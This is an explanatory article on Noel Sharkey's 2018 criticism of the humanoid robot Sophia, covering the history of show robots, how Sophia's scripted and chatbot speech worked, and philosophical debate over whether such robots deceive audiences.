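# Noel Sharkey's 2018 criticism of the robot Sophia as a misleading show robot

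## Sophia, show robots and the article of November 2018

Sophia is a talking humanoid robot with a woman's face, made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Since 2016 it has appeared on television, at business conferences and at the United Nations (UN). In November 2018 the roboticist Noel Sharkey criticised it in an article for Forbes, "Mama Mia It's Sophia: A Show Robot Or Dangerous Platform To Mislead?" Sharkey argued that Sophia was giving the public and policymakers a false picture of artificial intelligence (AI), including at the UN and in parliaments.

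The text of the Forbes article was not available for this account, which relies on Sharkey's other writings and on independent pages that discuss the article. One of these pages is *Putting Sophia or Diella on stage, ethically*, a blog post of 18 November 2018 by Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI ethics. Bryson (2018) mentions that Sharkey "just wrote a long one documenting the history of show robots", so the article came out that day or shortly before.

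Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, had long presented robots to audiences himself. He was head judge of *Robot Wars*, the BBC series in which home-built machines fight one another, and he organised robot competitions for young people in China and Egypt. He had also written a New Scientist article about Elektro, a celebrity robot of 1939. Mind Hacks' *The original sex machine* (2008) recommends the article as "completely charming".

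Sharkey is also a campaigner. He chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants a treaty against weapons that pick out and kill people without human intervention, and he co-founded the Foundation for Responsible Robotics. Times Higher Education reported that he had called in the journal Science for international guidelines on the ethical use of robots, and that he worried about children who might spend many hours a day with "robot minders".

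Sharkey discussed show robots again in a later paper with Amanda Sharkey, also a computer scientist at Sheffield. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2020) gives show robots in the leisure industry as an example of "harmless fun" that can also draw young people into engineering. A footnote adds that such robots become a problem when they lead to a general and harmful overestimation of what machines understand or can do.

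### Show robots before Sophia

A show robot is a robot built or used to perform for an audience, with largely prepared speech or movements. Show robots are older than computers. The Computer History Museum describes the flute players, writing automatons and other mechanical figures of the industrial age as mostly honest experiments, but it also lists some fakes, such as a chess-playing "Turk" with a person hidden inside.

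Britain's first modern show robot, Eric, dates from 1928. According to Science Museum Group's *Replica of Eric*, it stood in for the Duke of York, who had pulled out of opening an exhibition of model engineering at the Royal Horticultural Halls in London. Science Museum's *Rebuilding Eric* says that one of its makers, Captain W. H. Richards, brought connections from a career in the media, and the other, Alan Reffell, provided the engineering. Eric was an aluminium figure about six feet tall, and some 35,000 volts sent sparks between its teeth when it spoke. It could stand, move its arms, bow and sit down again, movements that the museum's curator Ben Russell calls "relatively simple" in WGBH's *London Museum Hopes to Reboot Eric, Britain's First Robot* (2016). Eric still toured the world, "standing, bowing and repeating canned phrases", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Museum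 Rebuilding Eric, Britain's First Robot*.

Elektro, which the American company Westinghouse showed at the 1939 World's Fair in New York, was more ambitious. It stood 2.1 metres tall, performed 26 tricks and told the crowd about its "very fine brain of 48 electrical relays". The historian Allison Marsh explains in *Elektro the Moto-Man Had the Biggest Brain at the 1939 World's Fair* that all the robot's replies came from gramophone records. Elektro seemed to obey an operator who spoke commands into a microphone, but the machinery registered only the rhythm of the words, which was three syllables, then one, then two, with pauses between. "Tell us how / old / you are" and "Count your age / with / fingers" both fit this pattern, so they could set off the same trick. Operators could vary the wording, but they kept to a fixed running order. The walking was also partly an illusion, since Elektro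 rolled on wheels along a track in the stage while one knee bent.

Marsh thinks it is wrong to dismiss Elektro as a publicity stunt, because its engineers really were trying to build a machine that responded to the voice. She also describes how the press exaggerated the abilities of an older Westinghouse robot. In 1928, ninety years before the Forbes article, the engineer Roy Wensley took Televox, a box of relays for operating electrical substations by telephone, and gave it a wallboard head, arms and legs. Reporters then wrote that it could run an entire home by remote control, and Wensley, who had built it, spent a great deal of effort correcting them.

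### How Sophia moves and speaks

Hanson Robotics presents Sophia as a social robot, a physical robot meant to interact with people through speech, gesture or facial expression. A social robot can also be a show robot. Thomas Riccio, a theatre director and professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, wrote characters for the company's robots on and off from 2005 and was its creative director from 2018 until early 2019. In *Sophia Robot* (2021), his ethnography of the company, Riccio calls social robots "inherently performance mediums". The ethnography is the most detailed description of how Sophia's performances came about.

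David Hanson, the founder, once sculpted for Disney, and his robots stand out for their faces. Sophia's skin is Frubber, a soft polymer that the company patented. The robot has more than 30 small motors, many of them connected to the inside of the face, which they pull into a smile or a frown. Greshko (2018) writes in *Meet Sophia, the Robot That Looks Almost Human* that the transparent skull lets people "literally peer into the head". Holes in the skull also let out heat. The robot runs so hot that it risks shutting itself down if it wears a wig or clothing for more than a short period.

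Sophia's software uses cameras in the robot's eyes and chest to detect faces. As of 2019 it could store and recognise about 30 faces, and a match triggered a small routine in which the robot widened its eyes, tilted its head and greeted the person by name.

Audrey Brown, one of Sophia's first writers, described to Riccio how the robot held a conversation. It recorded what a person said and sent the audio to Google's servers, which returned it as text without punctuation. Sophia's dialogue software searched that text for keywords and picked the best match from its database of responses. Writers had tagged the responses with facial expressions, so that the face moved with the words. During the search, the robot made programmed movements with its head, face and hands to keep up what Riccio calls "an illusion of thinking and feeling". The system usually could not handle a sentence with three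 or four clauses. The transcription also worked better with American English, and even British people sometimes put on an American accent to get better answers.

Sophia did not use this machinery in every appearance. In June 2018 Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, listed three modes of speech, and Riccio reprints the list. In the first, a "timeline editor" played scripted speech, which the company used for speeches and occasionally for press interviews with questions fixed in advance. In the second, a chatbot chose from a large stock of templated answers, and occasionally took a reply from an online source or generated one partly at random. The third used OpenCog, an experimental system designed with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Goertzel described OpenCog as still mostly in research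 and development. In an interview with the Consumer Technology Association, Hanson compared the conversational layer to "bots – like Alexa or Cortana", to which his team had added "emotional parameters".

The World Economic Forum (2017) published a conversation that gives an idea of how Sophia managed without a script. The interviewer asked about the differences between a book and its film. Sophia replied by asking whether the interviewer had ever expected to be "hanging out with a real-life robot like me". When the interviewer answered, the robot pulled a face and said nothing. When asked how it knew when to ask a question, it replied "Alright".

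The interviewer suspected that the change of subject was a way out of difficulty, and added that people do the same. Riccio's account makes that likely. When the software could not parse what it heard, it fell back on default responses, and part of his job on the earlier robots was to make such failures fit the character. After a lapse, the company's Einstein robot might apologise and say it had been thinking about black holes. Sophia's writers gave it a backstory in which it was only a few years old and "still learning", so that people would sympathise when it stumbled. This is good stagecraft, but it also means that an audience could mistake a software failure for personality.

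The best-known exchange came from a CNBC programme on which Hanson interviewed the robot. He asked whether it wanted to destroy humans, and Sophia said that it did, and smiled. The clip drew millions of views. Riccio reports that Brown wrote the line, along with others about dominating the human race, and that these lines "did what they were designed to do: draw media attention". He lists them among selections from the chatbot. A writer had also written most of what the chatbot could say, and the software mainly selected when to say it, so chatbot speech was not the robot's own, as people tend to assume when they contrast it with scripted speech.

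### How the company prepared a performance

Riccio reports that the company at first scripted 90% of Sophia's events, a figure he attributes to Jeanne Lim, the marketing chief who later ran the company. As the software developed, the robot could switch between script and chatbot during an appearance. It sometimes held whole conversations in chatbot mode, as in a 2018 session with the writer Deepak Chopra, but public events still ran mostly on scripts.

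Riccio prints several of Sophia's scripts. One is a dialogue he wrote for a commencement at the Rhode Island School of Design, between Sophia and the school's president, Rosanne Somerson. He also directed the rehearsal. Sophia asks when it can start as a student, and Somerson answers that there is an application process. The audience would have taken this for unscripted banter.

Corporate work was more routine. One or two writers drafted the text with the sponsor, Lim gave final approval, and much of the material came from earlier scripts with the names changed. For a banking seminar in 2017, the writer Hank Gerba had Sophia say it thought its capabilities would soon be advanced enough for it to "work for companies". This forecast came from a firm that was selling the robot's appearances. In 2018 a freelance writer, Aya Pog, wrote the lines in which Sophia recommended AI to high-ranking NATO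 officers as an aid to better decisions.

Money partly explains Sophia's many appearances. The robot earned $30,000 to $50,000 per appearance and $200,000 to $350,000 per commercial, and before the Covid-19 pandemic four or five copies were touring at once. Riccio admits that the writers' two aims, to develop a thoughtful character and to "keep the cash flowing", often conflicted.

He also asks whether Sophia is "an elaborate deception" and whether he was complicit in it. He answers that this is "a matter of perception", and that people should judge Sophia as art, since it was never state-of-the-art AI. Yet he later warns that the danger of such robots is that people "can be lulled into thinking robots think and feel on their own", which comes close to Sharkey's worry. Riccio helped to make the performances and plainly admires Hanson, so his evidence on scripting, which counts against the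 robot, is easy to believe. His statements that Sophia "can decide how to respond" and learns from conversation need more care, because he says he is not a programmer or engineer.

### From a festival stage to the United Nations

Sophia's early public appearances were typical of a show robot. It made its debut in March 2016 at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. *60 Minutes* interviewed the robot that October, and in April 2017 it appeared on *The Tonight Show*, where it beat the host, Jimmy Fallon, at rock-paper-scissors.

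On 11 October 2017, Sophia appeared at UN headquarters in New York, at a joint meeting of the General Assembly's Second Committee and the Economic and Social Council, and held a short conversation about artificial intelligence with the Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed. Riccio's list of sources includes a script that the Hanson Robotics writing team wrote for the meeting.

Two weeks later, on 25 October, the robot was on stage at an investment conference in Riyadh, where the CNBC presenter Andrew Ross Sorkin asked it about the dangers of AI. Sophia told him that he had been reading too much Elon Musk. The press liked the joke, and Shead, in *A Humanoid Robot Called Sophia Mocked Elon Musk*, wrote that the robot was "trolling" the billionaire. On the same day, Saudi Arabia announced that it was granting Sophia citizenship. According to Riccio, the announcement surprised Hanson, and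 the Saudis never defined what the grant meant; it had no legal status and no value beyond publicity. The grant drew a wave of criticism, and the company's women writers lobbied unsuccessfully for Hanson to give the citizenship back.

On 21 November 2017, at a business forum in Singapore, the UN Development Programme named Sophia its first Innovation Champion for Asia and the Pacific. No nonhuman had held a UN title before. By the time Sharkey's article appeared a year later, the robot had also met German chancellor Angela Merkel at a conference on technology and morals in Dresden and joined Ethiopian prime minister Abiy Ahmed for a televised press conference in Addis Ababa.

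## Sharkey's argument that deception is judged by its effects

Sharkey's complaint about Sophia is easiest to follow beside the theory of deception that he and Amanda Sharkey published two years later. Together they make an argument in four steps:

1. A robot's looks and speech lead people to overestimate what it can do.
2. Some of those people make decisions about the use and regulation of AI.
3. Their mistake can lead them to give machines tasks for which the machines are unfit.
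4. The people who present the robot therefore share responsibility for the result, whatever they intended.

The first three steps are empirical, and testing them requires evidence about audiences and officials, which a definition of deception cannot provide. Half of the second step is easy to accept, since Sophia did appear before heads of government and diplomats, but those appearances do not show that anyone there overestimated the robot. The third step is a prediction about cause and effect, and it is the hardest to check. The fourth is a moral claim, but it depends on the factual claim that the presenters could have foreseen the mistake.

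### A robot's appearance as a promise

The first step fits a rule from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have sold many robots. He writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is". The Roomba vacuum cleaner, a flat disk that fits under kitchen cabinets, does not look as if it could climb stairs, and it cannot. The Packbot, a military robot on tracks, looks able to cross rubble, and it did so in the wrecked reactor buildings at Fukushima in 2011.

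A face that smiles and frowns leads people to expect a lot from a robot. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks writes that people take a humanoid body as an implicit promise that the machine will eventually do everything a person can, and that fluent language lures them in the same way. He compares the effect to a fast talker's con. Sophia had both the body and the language, but writers had composed most of what it said, so the audience could learn very little about the software from a witty answer.

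Brooks was still making the point about appearance in December 2025, when The Star profiled him in *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* (2025) amid a "humanoid arms race". His own worry is that buyers will be disappointed by a glamorous robot and won't buy another. That gives manufacturers a commercial reason to be modest, but only if people take the robot home and try to use it. Sophia's audiences watched for a few minutes, with the company's staff in charge, and had no chance to find out whether it could do what its appearance suggested. A false impression of a robot's abilities is therefore likely to last longer with a show robot than with a vacuum cleaner.

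### Deception without intention

Sharkey and Sharkey published their paper online in November 2020 and in print in 2021. They never name Sophia in it. They mainly argue against the view that social robots involve no deception because nobody meant to deceive.

Some philosophers think deception requires intention. Thomas Carson, whom the Sharkeys quote, roughly defines it as "intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs". The Sharkeys side instead with Sissela Bok, who thinks that lying requires intention but deception does not. On her account, someone who passes on a false report in good faith does not lie, but the listener is still deceived. The Sharkeys apply this to designs as well as speakers, and focus on the person deceived rather than the deceiver. If a robot's appearance and programmed behaviour create the illusion that it is sentient, or that it understands or loves someone,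 they consider that deception, even if the makers only wanted to entertain.

Their first examples of unintended deception are animals. Black peppered moths are hard to see in polluted areas, and the viceroy butterfly, which birds could safely eat, has the markings of the monarch, which they avoid. Among people, the Sharkeys point to the ordinary baby dolls that carers give to people with dementia to stir memories and start conversations. Many of these people come to believe that the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some give up their own bed so that it can sleep well. The designers made the dolls as children's toys and did not intend this effect.

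The case closest to Sophia is Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people. Its makers wanted it to remind people of a pet and did not try to pass it off as an animal. The Sharkeys argue that Paro still deceives people who come to believe it feels or thinks.

These examples do not all support the theory equally well. Nobody designed the moth's dark colouring, but it has a function because it helps moths survive by hiding them from birds. The doll's effect on a person with dementia did not arise through this kind of selection. Sophia seems closer to the moth, since its writers reused old scripts and wrote some lines to attract the media. If a show's writers keep whatever impresses audiences, the show can become more misleading even if nobody intends to mislead.

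Under this definition, deception consists in a false belief, so Sharkey must also show that somebody holds that belief. He cannot prove this by describing Sophia's motors and scripts.

### When deception does harm

Deception in this sense is common, and Sharkey and Sharkey do not condemn all of it. An audience that knows some robotics can enjoy a show robot while looking for the trick, though Sharkey and Sharkey think this is less likely with naive audiences, young children or older people with cognitive limitations. They disagree with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that an imaginary relationship with a robot is wrong in itself because people have a duty to see the world as it is. They think a deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society, whatever the deceiver's motives.

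The Sharkeys are not quite consistent about whether deception must already have caused harm to be wrong. In their abstract, they call it wrong "when it leads to harmful impacts", but later they speak of assessing the "likely impact". The first wording would require Sharkey to show that Sophia's appearances had already done damage, while the second would require only a serious risk. The second fits the rest of the paper better, since the Sharkeys want people to foresee risks before a technology becomes too entrenched to restrain.

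One kind of harm is emotional and comes from believing that a robot cares. A baby left for long periods with a robot might not form a secure attachment to its parents. Children might come to prefer a companion that always agrees with them, and might confide in it without knowing who else receives the information. Relatives might visit an older person less because the robot seems to be enough company. The Sharkeys admit that much of this is speculative, because no ethics committee would approve the experiments needed to test it. They rely on indirect evidence, such as studies of children in Romanian orphanages and Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys that had only wire or cloth "mothers".

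The other kind of harm comes from overestimating what a machine understands or can do. People who do this may let the machine make decisions. A robot teacher might have to judge what counts as bad behaviour. Many teachers know that a robot could not replace them, but an education authority short of staff might be less sure. A robot minding a child would have to tell whether the child had picked up scissors for a craft project or to put them in a toaster. The Sharkeys' most extreme example is a weapon that decides whom to kill, which Noel Sharkey has long campaigned against.

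Sharkey's criticism of Sophia concerns overestimation, but it depends on one more step than these examples do. In the classroom and the nursery, people overestimate a robot and then give that same robot the job. Nobody proposed to put Sophia in charge of a school, so Sophia could cause this kind of harm only if someone who had watched it then expected too much of a different system, or of AI in general.

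In their footnote on show robots, the Sharkeys warn of this kind of general overestimation and cite "Sharkey, 2018". The only matching entry in the reference list is an August 2018 post about gender and race bias in AI, an odd source for a remark about show robots. The Forbes article from that November would fit much better. The Sharkeys also say they visited two of their web sources in December 2018, a few weeks after the Forbes article came out. They probably meant that article and left it off the list, but nothing in the paper proves it.

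### Responsibility and remedies

Sharkey and Sharkey first rule out blaming the robot. The roboticist Ronald Arkin reported that his robots had deceived an observer about their route, but a programmer had written the deceptive behaviour by hand. In an experiment where robots evolved misleading signals, people had still set up the conditions for that evolution. Users contribute to the deception by readily treating machines as living things, but the Sharkeys doubt that people have much choice in this.

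Robot marketers exaggerate, as in descriptions of the toy robot Cozmo as having "real emotions", and designers choose faces and voices that encourage the illusion. The Sharkeys borrow from the philosopher Andreas Matthias the idea of a deception that is "foreseen but not intended". Developers, programmers and sellers bear some of the responsibility for a harmful deception if they should have foreseen it, even if they didn't intend it, but they are not to blame for every misunderstanding. The paper barely covers hosts, but the same reasoning should apply to a broadcaster or conference organiser who puts a robot on stage and lets the audience think that it is talking freely.

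Many members of the public also seem to hold developers responsible for robot deception. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a 2024 survey in which almost 500 people rated different robot deceptions and tended to blame developers or owners for the unacceptable ones. They did so especially for what Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) calls hidden state deception, in which a robot conceals an ability it has. Sophia's critics make the opposite complaint, that the robot appears to have an ability it lacks, so the survey gives Sharkey only modest support.

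The Sharkeys' main remedy is to put the burden of proof on manufacturers, as with new medicines. Robots for babies, young children and vulnerable older people would be banned until their makers produced convincing evidence of benefit. A quality mark, already piloted by the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, would show that a product had passed ethical checks. The Sharkeys would also like laws to stop robot companions from using people's data to manipulate them, and limits on promotion that exaggerates what robots can do. Of these proposals, only the limits on promotion would clearly apply to a robot that gives speeches, such as Sophia.

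They also doubt that the law should make a robot keep reminding people that it is a machine. The reminder might not prevent attachment, and it could spoil the comfort that a patient takes in a robot pet. Redmalm and colleagues, in *Robot Dilemmas*, find a similar difficulty in care work, where both correcting a patient's false belief about a robot and leaving it alone can damage the relationship. A conference audience doesn't need that comfort, so plainly disclosing who wrote or controls the robot's words would take away little more than some of the fun.

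### Whether deception needs an intention

The Sharkeys' main opponents on intention are Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*. Tom Sorell had co-written the rules that he and Draper question, published as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), *Principles of robotics*. Under the fourth of these British principles, robots must not be designed to exploit vulnerable users by deception, and their machine nature should be transparent.

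According to the Sharkeys, Sorell and Draper define deception as "the intentional creation of false beliefs", and look for a belief that the robot is a real person or animal. Paro is not deceptive by this standard, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal. There are good reasons for such a strict standard. "Deception" is an accusation, and nobody calls a teacher a deceiver because a pupil misunderstood the lesson. Without the requirement of intention, careless engineers would be called deceivers along with swindlers. Sophia would clearly not count as deceptive either, since it has a transparent skull and hardly anyone can have mistaken it for a woman.

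But Sharkey is worried about a different belief. A person can know that Sophia is a robot and still think that it understood the question and worked out its own reply. The visible electronics do nothing to correct that belief, and may even encourage it by making the machine look advanced. The teacher, too, has a duty to correct the pupil once the misunderstanding comes to light. The Sharkeys therefore have the stronger argument about the belief, though they have less need of the word "deception". "Misleading" would make the same point with less offence, and the title of the Forbes article uses the verb "mislead".

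Sorell and Draper also think deception is wrong only when the deceiver is manipulating someone for selfish ends. On this view, the case against Sophia would depend on what its makers intended. Hanson Robotics charged fees for Sophia's appearances, so it had a financial interest in impressing people, but that does not prove it wanted them to believe anything false.

### Robot shows as magic

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh doubts that deception is the right word. *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) starts from a 1993 essay in which the software designer Bruce Tognazzini compared interface design to stage magic. Tognazzini thought illusions were acceptable as long as designers were honest about them, as magicians are when they claim no supernatural powers outside the theatre. Coeckelbergh objects that this still divides the world into a real version,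 which the designer knows, and a false one, in which the audience is trapped. In his view, spectators actively help to make the performance, which would not exist without them.

This objection is serious in Sophia's case. Most adults at a technology conference know that they are watching a show, and a presenter who asks the robot about its feelings is playing along. Calling them victims is condescending and also excuses them too easily. Coeckelbergh holds that people who take part in a performance share responsibility for it, which would include a politician who poses for a photograph with Sophia.

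Sharkey and Sharkey cite Coeckelbergh and accept his description of audiences that know the trick, but doubt that it applies to naive ones. Coeckelbergh nearly concedes this. He sees no problem "if everyone knows it was a show anyway", but he does see one if somebody claims the machine has emotions. He wants people to judge performances by their consequences, including unintended ones, and to ask who has the power to deceive. That last question counts against Sophia, because the company controlled most of the words and the audience mostly reacted.

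The two theories therefore agree more than their vocabulary suggests, but they differ on what a robot can really do. For Coeckelbergh, a robot's capacities depend on performance and on how people experience it. This is plausible for companionship, where the experience is much of what matters, but much less so for a robot that has to recognise a child in danger, because whether it detects the scissors does not depend on how convincing it was on stage.

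### Does every overrated product deceive?

This definition may be too broad. People overrate cars, diets and kitchen gadgets, often because of how the product looks. If causing a false belief is enough, all of these count as deceptive. Some owners grow attached even to the Roomba, which is Brooks's example of a robot that can do everything it appears able to do.

The Sharkeys could accept this without much damage to their theory, which holds that deception is wrong only if the false belief is harmful, and that the makers are to blame only if they could have foreseen the harm. An overrated robot nanny could endanger a child, as its makers ought to know, whereas an overrated kitchen gadget wastes some money.

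Televox, the Westinghouse robot whose abilities reporters exaggerated in 1928, is a harder case. By the Sharkeys' definition there was deception, caused partly by the head and limbs that Roy Wensley had added. But Wensley also tried hard to correct the reporters. The Sharkeys' theory can account for both facts, whereas a test of intention would clear him. On this reading, a presenter is at fault for seeing the mistake spread and not correcting it.

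The breadth does have a price. To call Sophia deceptive in the Sharkeys' sense is a weak charge until someone adds evidence of harm.

### Levels of deception in 2026

In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) mention Sophia in passing as a milestone that raised concern about "artificial persons". Their framework, which they call a preliminary draft, sorts humanlike machines into four levels based on how the machines present themselves rather than what users believe. Each level adds a claim to the one before.

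| Level | What the machine's design or words claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no deception | Nothing human | A plain robot vacuum cleaner |
| 1: transparent | Human likeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "I am just a robot" |
| 2: implicit | Human likeness and agency, meaning goals of its own | "I'll think about it" |
| 3: explicit | Human likeness, agency and selfhood, meaning feelings or a lasting identity | "I love our chats" |

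This scale addresses the worry about overrated products quite well. A vacuum cleaner stays at Level 0 if its owner gives it a name, but moves to Level 3 if its manufacturer programs it to say "I love to vacuum!" Babel and colleagues think Level 1 should be the standard for most applications. They would allow Level 3 only with prior consent and in rare cases, such as talking someone out of suicide. They also suggest that Level 3 may conflict with the European Union's AI Act, which bans some manipulative techniques and requires disclosure when people interact with AI.

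Babel and colleagues' framework does not settle the old disagreement about whether deception must be intentional. They say that humanlike design can amount to deception whether or not designers use it intentionally, yet they define deception as "a deliberate act". The Sharkeys' definition avoids this contradiction because it judges deception by its effects.

Sophia's face alone would put it at Level 1 or above. Its lines about wanting to destroy humans and the backstory its writers gave it belong at Level 3. Sophia freely told people that it was a robot, but under the framework this is not enough for Level 1 if it also claims to have wishes and a life story. However, the framework has no obvious place for fiction, and a ventriloquist's dummy would be at Level 3 too.

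It also works better for identifying false claims about minds than about abilities. In one experiment that Babel and colleagues discuss, a small humanoid robot tells people that its "computer vision system" has counted the jelly beans in a jar. They treat this statement mainly as a reminder that the speaker is a machine, close to Level 1. But it is also a claim about what the machine can do, and the levels do not depend on whether such a claim is true. Sophia could have opened every speech by saying that it was only a machine without feelings, and a listener might still have concluded that it had written the speech itself.

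## How other critics and Sophia's makers saw the robot

Sharkey joined an argument that had been going on for more than a year. Several AI specialists had complained about Sophia, and Hanson Robotics had answered some of them. The critics all thought the robot gave people a false idea of AI, but they disagreed about what was wrong with it and who was to blame.

### LeCun on the puppet and the press

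The bluntest critic was Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. On 4 January 2018 he shared an interview with the robot that Business Insider had published the month before, and wrote that Sophia was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic". He suggested calling it "Cargo Cult AI", "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI", all names for an impressive front with little behind it. He also told Business Insider that it was "complicit in this scam", according to the site's article *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*.

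Sophia's Twitter account replied that the robot was "a bit hurt" and did not pretend to be what it was not. The Verge's *Facebook’s head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* pointed out that a person had written the tweet. On 17 January LeCun answered on Facebook that the robot had no feelings, no opinions and "zero understanding of what it says". He called it a puppet and blamed its human "puppeteers". He added that people's comments would have been funny if they had not revealed how many of the commenters thought the puppet was intelligent.

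Those comments were the only evidence he gave. Like Sharkey, he mainly claims that people hold a false belief about the machine, but he is readier to blame the press. A website that prints a robot's answers as if the robot had thought of them can spread the mistake further than the company could alone. The word "scam", however, implies deliberate cheating, which Sharkey's theory does not require.

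The company's longest answer came in June 2018, when Riccio wrote a speech called "Sophia responds to Yann LeCun" for the robot to give at CogX, a conference in London. In the excerpts Riccio prints, the script has Sophia compare its arrival to that of an anthropologist among unknown people, ask what a true emotion is, and suggest that evoking emotions may be its role for now. The excerpts come closest to addressing LeCun's complaint about puppetry in a line saying that Sophia's physical presence belongs to "the humans who control the physical space". They never mention that a theatre professor wrote them, though Riccio offers them as an example of Sophia educating the public about AI.

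### Sharma and the Saudi citizenship

Kriti Sharma, then vice president of AI at the accounting-software company Sage, objected to presenting AI as an individual with a gender, which is a more basic complaint than the one about scripts. In *We're All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot*, published in Fortune two days after Saudi Arabia announced Sophia's citizenship, Sharma and Cianciolo (2017) argued that AI is a technology and a concept, shared by government, industry and universities, and that robots "should not pretend to be human at all". They wrote that giving AI a human platform misleads people about what it can do, and that talk of a robot takeover puts people off useful products and slows down the engineers who make them.

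Sharkey shares the worry about false impressions. But Sharma's objection would still apply if the presenter told the audience exactly who had written every line, because the robot would still have a woman's face and name. Sharkey, who had spent years presenting robots to audiences, does not object to show robots in general. Sharma is not against machines that converse either, having created Pegg, a virtual assistant for businesses. Sharma is mostly concerned about harm to the AI industry and its customers, while Sharkey worries about harm to people whom a badly chosen machine might teach, look after or shoot.

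Sophia's Saudi citizenship drew wider criticism. Saudi Arabia had only just decided to let women drive, and many people found it grotesque that the country was now giving rights to a female robot. In The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017), Bryson called it "obviously bullshit" and asked what it does to people to think that "you can have a citizen that you can buy". Goertzel disagreed strongly. He took the grant as a sign that the country wanted to be more progressive, and said that robot rights there seemed to be "correlated with increases" in human rights, such as the decision on driving. This argument is weak because one announcement cannot show a correlation, and the driving decision came first.

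A year later he said in The Next Web's *When you wish upon an algorithm* (2018) that the Saudi affair "wasn't my decision" and that nobody had held a meeting with him about it. He still thought it had started interesting conversations. By then he and Hanson were talking to the government of Malta about a citizenship programme for AI.

It was unclear exactly what Saudi Arabia had made a citizen. A company spokesperson told Quartz that Sophia was the "holistic entity and concept of Sophia", so an identical robot would not have its own identity. This definition suited the company, which sent several copies on tour, but it comes close to saying that Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a brand. The company's writers responded to the criticism by giving the chatbot more lines about women's rights, racial equality and the environment. Riccio admits that the robot's words on behalf of women had little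 real-world effect.

### Bryson's conditions for sharing a stage

In a post of 18 November 2018, Bryson counted Sharkey's article among the good ones on how the press presents Sophia. Bryson also warned the robot's critics that "puppet" would become a worse and worse metaphor as AI improved, and so thought the discussion on Twitter focused too much on robots being puppets.

The warning was a good one, because the puppet comparison depends on people writing the robot's words, as writers did for most of Sophia's in 2018. Since then, language models have become able to produce fluent answers that nobody wrote beforehand. A critic who had relied on the comparison would have little to say against a robot that used such a model, even though a company would still have chosen the model, written its instructions and billed the customer.

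Bryson therefore asked who was responsible for the robot. The occasion was an invitation to the World AI Show in Mauritius, whose organisers had announced Sophia as if it were a human speaker. Bryson first refused in two sentences, calling a robot keynote "this kind of fraud". The organisers wrote back at length about what the meeting meant for Africa, and Bryson replied that it would not help African farmers to deceive them "about who actually controls technology". The second letter set two conditions:

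1. The organisers had to make clear that the robot was reading a keynote prepared by somebody else, and say which person or organisation stood behind the words.
2. One of the robot's programmers had to sit on the panel with it and answer any questions from the other panellists.

The second condition requires more, because a programmer on stage has to explain what the software would do if somebody changed the question, while an audience can miss or forget a line in the programme.

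Bryson could not make the journey in the end, but heard by 30 November that the organisers had made clear that the keynote was completely scripted. Bryson had also asked them to name the writers and put a programmer on the panel, but the follow-up does not mention whether they did. They introduced Sophia as a Saudi citizen, which Bryson calls false because the citizenship was only honorary. Bryson later appeared with Sophia at a banking event whose organisers also admitted how they had scripted it. Both events kept their robot, so disclosure does not seem to have harmed the organisers much.

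In late 2025 Bryson used the same approach against Diella, an AI system that Albania had given the title of minister. The organisers of a Vienna conference for International Anti-Corruption Day had invited Bryson to join a panel that was to include Diella. In two letters, Bryson accused them of giving a platform to "regulatory capture and evasion" at an event about corruption. Sophia's hosts had at least admitted to the script, but as far as Bryson knew, nobody had said who programmed Diella or whose interests it represented. Bryson promised to ask on stage how the "minister" was built, who answered for its actions and how its decisions were logged. Bryson would also ask what a minister without legal personality could be, since Albania had signed up to a UNESCO recommendation that, on Bryson's reading, denies legal personality to AI systems.

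On 9 December 2025 the organisers replied that the AI "minister" would not take part and that they had chosen in-person speakers. Bryson considers this a good outcome, although the organisers did not say that the letters had changed their minds. They also said they hoped to work with Bryson "on future occasions", which suggests that they had dropped Bryson from the panel too.

The harm Sharkey describes begins when people overestimate a machine. Bryson's criticism overlaps with his but can apply even when they don't, because someone could judge Diella's abilities perfectly and still not know whom to hold accountable for a bad decision.

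### Who gained from the tour

In *The political choreography of the Sophia robot* (2020), Jaana Parviainen and Mark Coeckelbergh ask which commercial and state interests the robot's world tour served, rather than how intelligent Sophia was.

The Saudi case fits this approach well. On the day it announced the citizenship, the kingdom also presented its plans for Neom, a $500 billion business zone where it expected robots to one day outnumber people. Riccio thinks that Hanson's acceptance of the citizenship "says much about ethical compromise" by a company in constant need of investors. The British Council describes the citizenship as careful marketing meant to present Saudi Arabia as a leader in technology. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, brought the robot to Addis Ababa to encourage the country's young technology sector.

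This weakens part of Sharkey's argument. He feared that Sophia would mislead policymakers, but a politician can want a photograph with a famous robot without believing anything false about it. Some of the officials in these pictures may have understood that Sophia was a show and used it to mislead their own voters.

### Goertzel's defence

Neither Goertzel nor Hanson seems to have replied to Sharkey directly. They made their case for Sophia in interviews, most of them given before Sharkey's article, and in comments about LeCun.

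Goertzel openly acknowledged that Sophia used scripts, and he told Business Insider that he had never pretended the robot was close to human-level intelligence. He told The Verge it was "not ideal" that some people credited Sophia with AGI. The British Council quotes him as writing that Sophia was "smarter than humans in some ways", but a machine can outperform humans at some tasks without having human-level intelligence.

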